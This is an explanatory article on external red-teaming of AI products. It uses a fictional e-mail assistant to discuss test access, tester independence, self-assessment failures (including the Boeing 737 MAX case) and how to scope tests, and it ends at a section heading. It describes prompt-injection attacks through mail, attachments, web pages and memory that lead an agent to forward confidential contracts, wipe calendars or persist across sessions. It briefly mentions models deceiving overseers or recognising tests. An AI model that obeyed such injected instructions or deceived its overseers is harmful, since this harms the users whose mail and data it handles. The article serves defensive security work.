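# External Red-Teaming of AI Products: Black-Box and Gray-Box Testing, and Why Self-Assessment Is Not Enough

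## What external red-teaming is and what a security pass claims

External red-teaming is security testing in which people outside the company that makes an AI product attack it, with permission, to find out whether its defenses hold. The practice comes from penetration testing, which developed around the US government's shared computers in the 1960s. OpenAI began inviting outside red teams in 2022. A buyer of AI software may now see the result as a single line in a sales document saying that the product has passed an external security test.

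A fictional company sells an e-mail assistant that reads a customer's incoming messages and attachments, searches the web, sends mail in the customer's name and edits the customer's calendar. The company licenses the language model from a large AI developer. It built the rest itself: the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, the connections to the mailbox and calendar, a filter that screens outgoing mail, a log that staff watch for odd behavior, and the customer accounts.

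### The product and its surfaces

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an AI model, which is an algorithm trained on data to make predictions or decisions, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, software, hardware and interfaces. An AI product is a system in this sense, because it includes everything the customer uses, including the filters, monitoring and accounts. The difference matters to a buyer because most published testing concerns models. For example, a developer's tests showing that a licensed model refuses to write malicious software are weak evidence about whether a stranger's e-mail can get the assistant to forward a confidential contract. That depends just as much on the outgoing filter and on what the mailbox connection allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,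 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing a part in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

One model also reaches its users in many ways, a point AI developers stressed to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *FLARE-AI* surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, with optional modes such as extended thinking, and people use it on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. A weakness in one of these setups may be absent from another.

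A surface is any point where an outsider's input can reach the product, or where its output or actions can leave it. Vassilev's slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show a business chatbot with documents, databases and the web on one side and the applications it can trigger, including e-mail, on the other. For the e-mail assistant, the inward surfaces are message text, attachments and web pages, and the outward surfaces include sent mail and calendar changes. Search queries are easy to overlook, but they are also an outward surface because they leave the company and could carry private text. The inward surfaces expose the assistant to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI reads, such as an e-mail or web page, make it act against its user. An attacker who knows the customer's address can e-mail such instructions without having an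 account.

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

Red-teaming is an authorized attack on a system by people or software trying to make it fail as a real attacker would. In AI, the term now covers more than security. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, a fault that involved no break-in. An earlier team did red-teaming in the narrower security sense when it found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the safeguards against sexual images in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

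External red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors who work under specific constraints and try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. In ordinary software, that means finding a way in. An attacker targeting the e-mail assistant may not need to break in, because the model already has permission to read and send mail and the attacker can try to make it misuse that permission. A red team for an AI product has to test for both kinds of attack.

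A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It allows comparison between products, but unlike a human attacker, it doesn't adapt when a defense blocks the first attempt. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers most where a capability is too new to have a reliable benchmark. They also describe how red teamers' work can be used to build automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from its red teamers' prompts and turned the result into an automated test.

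An audit is broader than red-teaming and need not involve any attack. Brundage and colleagues define it as a methodical review, by a qualified examiner, of what a company does, records, builds and claims. Based on that evidence, the examiner can vouch that the company has told the truth or meets a given standard. They also grade audits by the level of assurance each provides. An auditor might read the red team's report on the e-mail assistant and ask whether the company fixed what the team found.

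### From tiger teams to GPT-4

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces concern about computer security to time-sharing, the 1960s technique that let several people use one machine at once, so that one user's data sat in memory beside another's. The Rand Corporation, a research organization, ran penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the US government. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson reported to the US Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get around the controls of existing systems. Willis Ware, who had led an earlier study, later called the operating systems of that decade "Swiss cheese in terms of security loopholes."

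Penetration testing then became a requirement for some official security ratings. The US government's criteria for rating secure computers effectively took their final form in 1983. According to a guideline from IATAC, a US defense information center, a system needed penetration testing to earn the top class, A1, or either of the two below it, B3 and B2. These ratings were an early precursor of the security pass, and they were based on a published standard.

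OpenAI has used outside red teams for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. With GPT-4, in 2023, they moved to a language model, and OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. From then on outside organizations also ran evaluations of their own on early versions. By November 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described three forms of outside assessment:

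- **Independent evaluation.** An outside laboratory applies its own methods to a question about risk. For GPT-5 the questions included offensive cybersecurity and whether the model would deceive its overseers.
- **Methodology review.** Outsiders check the developer's experiment instead of repeating it. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, because few groups elsewhere had the infrastructure to rerun the large-scale training involved.
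- **Expert probing.** Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score it in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts judged how far a version that refuses nothing would help a novice.

OpenAI distinguishes all three from red-teaming, which it describes as a way to stress-test particular safeguards in detail and supply data for later evaluations. A product can therefore be accurately labeled "externally tested" on its data sheet even if no outsider has attacked its defenses.

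### Access and independence

Security testers classify tests by how much the tester knows about the system. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning the same way. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but can send it queries, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* gives a low-privilege user account as a typical example of gray-box information in conventional penetration testing.

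A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, and has only public information. Someone who subscribes to the e-mail assistant and tests it by sending mail to the new account has this kind of access. Gray-box access adds some hidden information or controls, such as the assistant's standing instructions, the model's reasoning traces, the outgoing filter's verdicts, or a version with that filter switched off. Authors disagree about where gray-box access begins and ends. A tester with white-box access can inspect the full internals: the weights (the numbers that training produced), the activations (the values the model computes as it runs), and the architecture. The e-mail company can't grant white-box access because it doesn't hold the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a company that deploys somebody else's model, as this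 one does, as the standard case of gray-box access.

Longpre and colleagues place testers on a spectrum of independence. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers are contractors, and third-party testers are outsiders with no such tie. Testers are independent if they can choose their methods, reach an unfavorable verdict and report it without losing money or access. Companies use the labels loosely. OpenAI calls its outside assessors "third party," yet it offers all of them compensation, has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and reviews and approves what they publish. A tester who accepts pay on those terms is second-party under Longpre and colleagues' definitions.

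*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* defines access by what an investigator can obtain and not by the investigator's institutional role, on the ground that the same party may hold different access on different occasions. That leaves every combination open:

| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-party** | Staff who attack the finished product from an ordinary customer account | Staff of a company that licenses its model and holds only logs and tool records | A model developer's own researchers |
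| **Second-party** | A hired firm with a customer account | A hired firm with design documents and a version without filters | A hired firm that examines the weights on the developer's premises |
| **Third-party** | A researcher who buys a subscription | A government institute that receives reasoning traces | A university group that studies a model with public weights |

Most testing of commercial products tends to have either substantial access or independence, but not both. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own statements may rest on substantial insider access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have that credibility but lack the access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that developers often restrict outside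 evaluators to black-box access. So a buyer who hears that a test was "independent" still has to ask what the testers could see, and one who hears that they had "full access" still has to ask whether they were free to publish a bad result.

### What a security pass asserts

A security pass is a statement that a named version of a product met a stated criterion under a stated test. For the e-mail assistant a usable one might read:

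> Between November 2 and November 20, 2026, two testers attacked version 4.1 of the assistant through incoming mail, attachments and web pages. They knew only what any customer knows. In 600 attempts they never got the assistant to send mail that its user had not approved.

The wording specifies the version, surfaces, attacker, effort, criterion and date. If any one of these is missing, the claim either covers more than was tested or cannot be checked.

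The version tested matters because testers often receive a different one from customers. Ahmad and colleagues list four possibilities, from an early model without safeguards to the live product. Only the live product fully represents the protections in force, including abuse detection and response, but testing it produces results only after users already have the product.

The claim is also limited to the surfaces and the kind of attacker tested. Version 4.1 withstood outside attackers who knew only what customers know. The pass does not cover a former employee who remembers the standing instructions, or attacks through calendar invitations, which the testers did not try.

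Testing effort varies a good deal. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while their classification of evaluation periods includes ones longer than 20 business days. The two fictional testers had 15 business days.

The criterion determines what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, so there can be no flaw without a policy. The policy in the example covers only unapproved mail, so the pass would still be literally true if an attack leaked a customer's letters through the search query or wiped the calendar.

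Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and user behavior change. They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a condition fails. For the e-mail assistant, the obvious condition is that the supplier has not replaced the underlying model.

### Why "no flaw found" differs from "no flaw"

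Even a complete and honest pass does not show that the product is secure, partly for a logical reason. Calling a system secure is a universal claim, as *SoK* (2024), a study of guarantees in software security, points out, and no amount of favorable evidence confirms a universal claim. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the argument with sets. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in proves that a system is outside Y, but no observation can prove that a system is inside it, because however long we wait, the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley mentions using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not make the password secure.

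A tester can observe whether a system meets a list of chosen goals, and a security pass is a claim that it does. Concluding that the system also belongs to Y requires assuming that meeting those goals is enough to prevent bad outcomes. One attack of a kind that nobody listed refutes this assumption, even though the pass remains true.

The rest of the reason is practical. A test can miss a real flaw, which is called a false negative, and this sometimes happens by chance. Suppose one kind of attack on the e-mail assistant works once in a thousand tries. If each try is independent, testers who spend all 600 attempts on it still have about a 55% chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries it on 5,000 customers will almost certainly succeed at least once. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces false negatives, since testers who can see inside the system have more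 ways to find flaws that plain queries miss.

A security pass is also limited by the testers' skill. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the Anderson study, thought a system might survive a tiger team only because the team lacked the skill or imagination to break in. He had also seen owners spend millions of dollars on securing systems, yet serious teams seemed to get in every time, even after expensive repairs to the holes that earlier teams had found.

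## Deciding whether the developer's own testing is enough

The company that sells the e-mail assistant will have tested it before any customer does. A buyer who sees good results has to decide whether to rely on them or also pay for an outside test. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a self-assessment, in which a developer's own staff run the tests and judge the results. Developers have a limited view of how their systems can cause harm outside the company, and they profit from a favorable answer.

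Those two reasons cover several different failures, and honest staff can remedy only some of them. Much of the best-documented evidence comes from aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, approve designs on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because both crashes involved the same piece of software. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives a fuller account of how the arrangement worked.

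### Commercial pressure on the verdict

Suppose that a week before launch, the e-mail company's test lead finds that an attack through attachments works once in every fifty tries. Fixing it would delay the launch, and the manager who would have to announce the delay also decides the test lead's next promotion. The product can still ship on time without anyone lying if the lead rates the flaw as minor or agrees to leave attachments for the next round of tests. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early.

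Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about such pressure in 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about consequences if they reported it. Brundage and colleagues describe the 29% as afraid to report safety concerns, which is broader than the wording the committee quotes. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered staff on a range of airliners, so the figures are not specific to the MAX. According to a Wall Street Journal story reposted on a pilots' forum, more than 500 employees answered, and over 80% were confident Boeing had procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% felt undue pressure and were confident that Boeing had such procedures.

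A survey of perceptions can't show how many approvals were wrong, but the committee did identify where the pressure came from. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing on the plane's electronics to lower costs. Regression testing checks that a change has not broken something that worked before.

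The problem continued after the crashes. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* says that 44% of safety engineers reported undue pressure in a 2019 survey. In a later survey, 49% thought interference by management had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had grown worse. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1% of respondents to a survey Boeing commissioned still had some concern about retaliation.

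All of this evidence is about aircraft, and it applies to AI only to the extent that the incentives are similar. They look similar here, and the e-mail company's customers have less protection than airline passengers did, because no regulator checks the company's sign-off. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself remove the pressure, because the firm may soften its findings to please whoever pays it, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, showed.

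### Blind spots shared by builders and testers

People who design a product make assumptions about how others will use it, and the colleagues who test it tend to share those assumptions. If the e-mail company's engineers assume that calendar invitations come from colleagues, they may not filter them, and the in-house testers may not attack through them. The product could then pass the test with the vulnerability undetected. Brundage and colleagues connect this to groupthink, the tendency of people in a close team to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

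MCAS, the software involved in both Boeing crashes, pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain conditions. Boeing let it act on a single sensor's reading and assumed that pilots would counteract a malfunction, although most of them did not know the software existed. According to the committee's record, at least some people inside Boeing saw the weakness. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about what pilots would do if it activated repeatedly. The company did not act on these concerns, so an outside tester might have helped mainly by being harder to overrule.

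*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the AI developer's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous material. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, and the company had not noticed it earlier. So a developer with specialized safety staff can overlook a gap in its own safeguards for most of a year. Outsiders might not have found it sooner, because a tester with only customer access may be unable to tell whether a classifier missed a request or judged it harmless.

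There is also evidence that outsiders have found problems that remained after in-house testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues before release, which developers then fixed. They add that in conventional security, penetration testers can find critical vulnerabilities that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. But the outsiders in these cases tested after the in-house teams, which might have found some of the same flaws with another month of work.

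### Limited coverage

A team may know exactly where a product is exposed and still lack the time to test every route an attacker could take. The e-mail assistant's three main inward surfaces and three outward ones make nine routes from an attacker's input to a harmful action. If the assistant has two model settings and reads mail in ten languages, there are 180 combinations, and a team with time for 600 attempts can try each one about three times.

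Testers concentrate on the routes they consider most dangerous, so the value of the test depends on that judgment. Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. The U.S. House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes concluded that doing so would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. An e-mail company that labels the calendar "low risk" makes the same kind of choice, and a customer who reads only the final results will not see it.

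*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) argues that AI developers need an organized way to learn about flaws from people outside the company. It points to flaws that transfer between different companies' systems, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A summary of that paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel), adds that developers who do not get regular reports from users will miss important flaws and fix others more slowly. If someone has already found the e-mail assistant's weakness in a competitor's product, an in-house team that tests only its own product has no obvious way to hear about it.

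The paper proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every affected company. Its 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. It is a position paper that supports the claim in its title with expert argument and experience from software security, and it does not measure how many flaws in-house teams miss.

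Two outside testers working for three weeks cannot try 180 combinations thoroughly either. They add the most when they attack what the in-house team left out, so they need that team's list of what it tested and what it skipped.

### Defenses tuned to known tests

Suppose the in-house team collects 500 e-mails with hidden instructions and finds that 60 get past the assistant's defenses. The engineers adjust the filter and rerun the same 500 e-mails until only two get through. The company can truthfully report that it blocks 99.6% of the attacks in its test. But the engineers tuned the filter on those e-mails, so the figure mostly measures how well the filter fits them, rather than how well it would stop a real attacker, who will write a new message, watch what happens and change it.

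Researchers have reported near-perfect results for defenses that later failed when testers adapted their attacks to them. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pattern in penetration testing, where an attacker can get through a company's several layers of defense by finding the hole in each one. They also list contamination among the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. When test material gets into a model's training data, a good score may reflect familiarity with the questions.

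All of this can happen even when a developer acts in good faith. A developer can reduce the problem without outsiders by hiding part of the test set from its engineers, or by employing attackers who change tactics when a defense blocks them. Outside tests can develop the same problem. Once the company has trained its filter on the outside team's successful attacks, repeating those attacks shows little about whether the filter would stop a new one.

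### Selective reporting

A company can mislead a buyer with accurate figures by leaving out the unfavorable ones. If in-house attacks on the e-mail assistant succeed 0% of the time through message text, 1% through web pages and 14% through attachments, the company can quote only the 0% in its sales document. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers can rarely tell from public information about AI systems whether negative findings were softened or withheld.

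At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no duty to share it, and the committee acknowledges that not all the omissions it documented broke FAA rules. The 2016 survey on undue pressure reached Congress through an individual and, according to Bloomberg, was not among the documents Boeing formally provided.

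A recent AI example concerns risk reporting rather than product security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered among other things how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

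*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was slightly under two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be above two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain it was. The same omission would matter for a product whose attack success rate falls just under the pass mark.

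The August report is evidence of candor too. It includes a section on the limits of its own argument, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blogger thezvi had been skeptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. His praise was conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which readers of the public report cannot check.

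### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A company that tests thoroughly and reports everything can still produce a document that looks just like a careless competitor's. Brundage and colleagues describe the market effect as adverse selection, in which responsible developers spend more on safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. Buyers who cannot tell these developers apart have little reason to pay extra for the more responsible one's product.

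Reviewers who see only a company's internal analysis can judge whether its conclusions follow from the facts given, but they have to take those facts on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked this way in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Judging the argument can be useful in itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to update the public version.

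Deeper access lets a reviewer check more of the facts, but the public may not see them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public still has to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's because METR does not sell the models.

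A product's terms of service may also restrict a customer who wants to check it directly. Longpre and Appel note that terms banning "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws. The buyer of the e-mail assistant should find out whether the contract allows attacks on the buyer's own account.

### The case for relying on the developer

In-house testers have advantages that outsiders will rarely match. They can read the design documents, the filter's logs and the record of earlier incidents, while most outside evaluators have only black-box access. Staff can work on a product for as long as the company develops it, whereas outside evaluators may have less than a week. Brundage and colleagues estimate that current outside assessments involve only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Some tests, such as those of OpenAI's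 gpt-oss, also need more computing power than most outside groups have.

An in-house team can also test every update, fix a flaw the same afternoon and rerun the attack that exposed it. Outside assessments of AI usually cover a system at one point in time, and companies often update the system without giving the evaluators another look. For a product like the e-mail assistant, which may change every week, regular internal testing could well prevent more harm than one excellent outside test a year.

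Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a broader argument on the forum LessWrong. He distinguishes generating facts about an AI system from analyzing existing evidence, and suspects that outsiders should generate only a small subset of the facts in a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. He is writing about the overall risk from advanced AI, but the point also applies to an e-mail assistant. Only the company knows how many staff watch the log at night, how quickly they respond to an alert and which of its systems can delete a customer's mail. An outside assessor would need too much time to establish every such fact independently.

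Aviation also offers some support for delegation. Brundage and colleagues call commercial aviation's safety record exceptional, and manufacturers' staff did much of the certifying while that record was built. Government agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, so some reliance on the manufacturer's engineers is hard to avoid. Outside review can also fail. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

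These are strong reasons for a company to test its own product and for outsiders to use the results, but they mostly concern how well a team can find flaws. Commercial pressure and selective reporting affect what happens after someone finds one, and better access to the product corrects neither. Brundage and colleagues, who favor outside auditing, also treat penetration testing as a complement to in-house security work.

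The evidence above doesn't measure how much outsiders add, because it includes no controlled comparison of internal and external testers on the same AI product. Such a study would give two similarly skilled teams the same version, access and time, then count how many flaws each team found and how many it reported. Case histories cannot show whether outsiders found more flaws because of their perspective or simply because the product was tested again.

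### What the developer's tests can support

A company's report that it found a flaw is stronger evidence than its report that it found none. Admitting a flaw costs the company something, so there is little reason to doubt the admission. A clean result is what the company would want to announce in any case, and it could come from a secure product, a weak test or an incomplete report. The e-mail company's possible claims therefore need different amounts of outside support:

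| Claim | What the company's own testing can support |
|---|---|
| "We found and fixed a flaw in version 4.0." | Strong support for the flaw. The buyer should ask for evidence that a fresh variation of the attack also fails. |
| "Version 4.1 does better than 4.0 on our test." | Good support if the test stayed the same and the engineers did not tune the product to it. |
| "The assistant cannot delete mail." | Good support if design documents show that the mailbox connection lacks that permission. The buyer can often confirm it in a trial account. |
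| "Our staff answer alerts within an hour." | Reasonable support from complete logs, which an outsider can sample. |
| "Attackers cannot make the assistant send unapproved mail." | Weak support. Outsiders should attack the product and adapt when a defense stops them. |
| "We found no other serious problems." | Very weak support unless someone outside has seen all the results. |

Whether the developer's own testing is enough also depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would cause. European product rules already follow this principle. As Brundage and colleagues explain, manufacturers of many goods may declare for themselves that a product meets safety requirements, but they must test it against agreed standards, keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility. High-risk products also need review by an accredited outside body.

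For a buyer of AI software, the developer's own test results and a short trial may be enough if the e-mail assistant only drafts replies, cannot send anything and works in an account with no confidential mail. If the assistant can read contracts and send mail without approval, a single successful attack could send those contracts to a stranger. The buyer then needs outside testing of at least the ways that could happen.

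### When outside testing is expected or required

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate the models and conduct adversarial testing. A developer's own staff may do this testing. But developers can also sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess the model in addition to their own staff.

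The code makes two exceptions. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe comparison. The signatory makes that comparison itself, so this exception rests partly on self-assessment. A signatory can also proceed if it searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

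As of early December 2026, no general US federal law required outside testing of AI products. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the arrangement works as licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

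California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior and information security, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only information security.

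Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

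These rules and proposals target the developers of advanced models. They could lead to outside testing of the model that the e-mail company licenses, but they would not require anyone to attack the finished assistant, with its mailbox connection and outgoing filter. A customer who wants that test has to ask for it in the purchase contract.

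## Choosing which parts of the product to test, and against whom

If a purchase contract requires only "an external security test," the supplier decides what that means. The e-mail company could hire someone to type hostile requests into the chat window for two days, and the report would satisfy the clause. To get a useful test, the customer has to specify what the testers should attack, whom they should imitate and what they should try to make happen.

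### From a vague aim to a scope

A test question is more useful when it specifies a surface, an attacker and a harm, because both sides can then agree afterward on whether the testers succeeded. For the e-mail assistant, such a question is whether a stranger who knows only the customer's address, and who has a month and $5,000, can use an e-mail to make the assistant send a confidential contract outside the company. Testers can't demonstrate an answer to a question as broad as "Is it secure?"

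Published guidance also starts with the goal. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks developers to evaluate their safeguards in five steps, the first of which is to state what the safeguards must achieve. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, testers set objectives and scope and learn how the system works, then list the threats, and then write attack scenarios. Testers who start from a favorite attack tend to test the places where that attack usually works.

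The harm is the hardest part to word. "Leaking data" could mean revealing anything from a customer's first name to a merger agreement. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests avoiding long lists of forbidden behavior by closely restricting what the model may do and using red-teaming to probe that boundary. For example, the e-mail assistant might be allowed to send mail only to people the user named in the current request. A tester can then check the sent folder for violations. This rule would still miss a message to the right person with altered bank details, so the scope should also list a few specific harms. It should also define whether an attack counts if the assistant tells the user about it, because a user who sees a warning may be able to limit the damage.

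### Defining the attacker

Nobody can tell whether three days of testing is enough without specifying the attacker's skill, budget, time and starting point. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) does this for a hypothetical developer that wants to show its AI assistant won't help people cause large-scale harm. Its "novice" attacker has little or no experience in the relevant field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer can then check that its red teamers are more competent than this person on average and have at least the same resources.

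Testers need a different profile for a thief who wants one company's contracts. The thief may be more skilled than the novice and may need only one successful message.

It is easy to underestimate the access an attacker starts with. A stranger can't open the victim's mailbox, but can buy a subscription to the same assistant and practice on it, so that the victim receives only the attack that works. Testers who play the stranger should have an account to practice on too.

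Attackers can also use attacks developed by more skilled people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An amateur may therefore use an attack that an expert developed against a harder target, and a test scope that limits testers to attacks they invent themselves would miss this. The contest tested models in set scenarios, so it can't show how the e-mail assistant's own filter would have performed.

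### The surfaces of the e-mail assistant

The table below assumes that the assistant also keeps notes about the customer between sessions and can sign in to the customer's online file storage. The sums and times are illustrative, and a buyer would set them according to what the mailbox is worth to a thief.

| Surface | Attacker and starting access | Skill, money and time | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
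| Chat | A paying customer who wants to commit fraud | No security training, $500, one week | The assistant sends fraudulent mail in bulk |
| Incoming mail | A stranger who knows the customer's address and has practiced on a trial account | Can adapt published attacks, $5,000, one month | The assistant forwards a confidential contract |
| Attachments | A criminal posing as one of the customer's suppliers | Experienced in fraud, $20,000, three months | The assistant passes on false bank details as genuine |
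| Web pages | The owner of a site that the assistant may find in a search | Can build convincing sites, $5,000, one month | Private text leaves the company in a search query |
| Tools | Someone who has hijacked the model through mail, a file or a web page | Same as for the original attack | The assistant wipes the calendar or sends mail nobody requested |
| Memory | A stranger whose message the assistant has read once | Can adapt published attacks, $5,000, two months | A planted note changes what the assistant does in later sessions |
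| Linked accounts | Someone who controls one hijacked session but has no passwords | Expert in both software and AI attacks, $50,000, three months | The attacker opens the customer's stored files |
| Filters and monitoring | A customer or stranger who sees whether an attack worked but not why | Patient, $5,000, three months | Confidential mail leaves without a block or an alert |
| Account enforcement | A banned customer with new addresses and payment cards | No security training, $1,000, one month | The banned customer is back the same day |

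Incoming mail, attachments and web pages all expose the assistant to prompt injection, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls agent hijacking. CAISI attributes the weakness to developers generally combining their own trusted instructions with outside material in a single input. The three surfaces still need separate rows because the attackers differ. An e-mail sender chooses the victim, while a website owner has to wait for an assistant to visit and may not know whose it is.

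The damage a hijacked assistant can do depends on its permissions. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, reports that the software security nonprofit OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. The term means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work requires. Filling in the table can reveal this problem before the company pays a tester. If the assistant never needs to delete calendar entries, the company can remove that permission and narrow the scope of the test.

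Memory and linked accounts let an attack spread beyond the conversation where it started. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn* describes exploits that the security company Zenity demonstrated at a conference in 2025. Its researchers hijacked widely used business agents without any action by the user, made the compromise persist in memory and impersonated users. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it presented these as working exploits. A tester who resets the assistant after every attempt would miss attacks that persist in memory.

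The last two rows of the table are defenses, and they protect against different people. A ban can stop a fraudulent customer, but not a stranger who attacks by e-mail and has no account. The testers should also check whether a hijacked assistant could send so much suspicious mail that the company suspends the innocent customer.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

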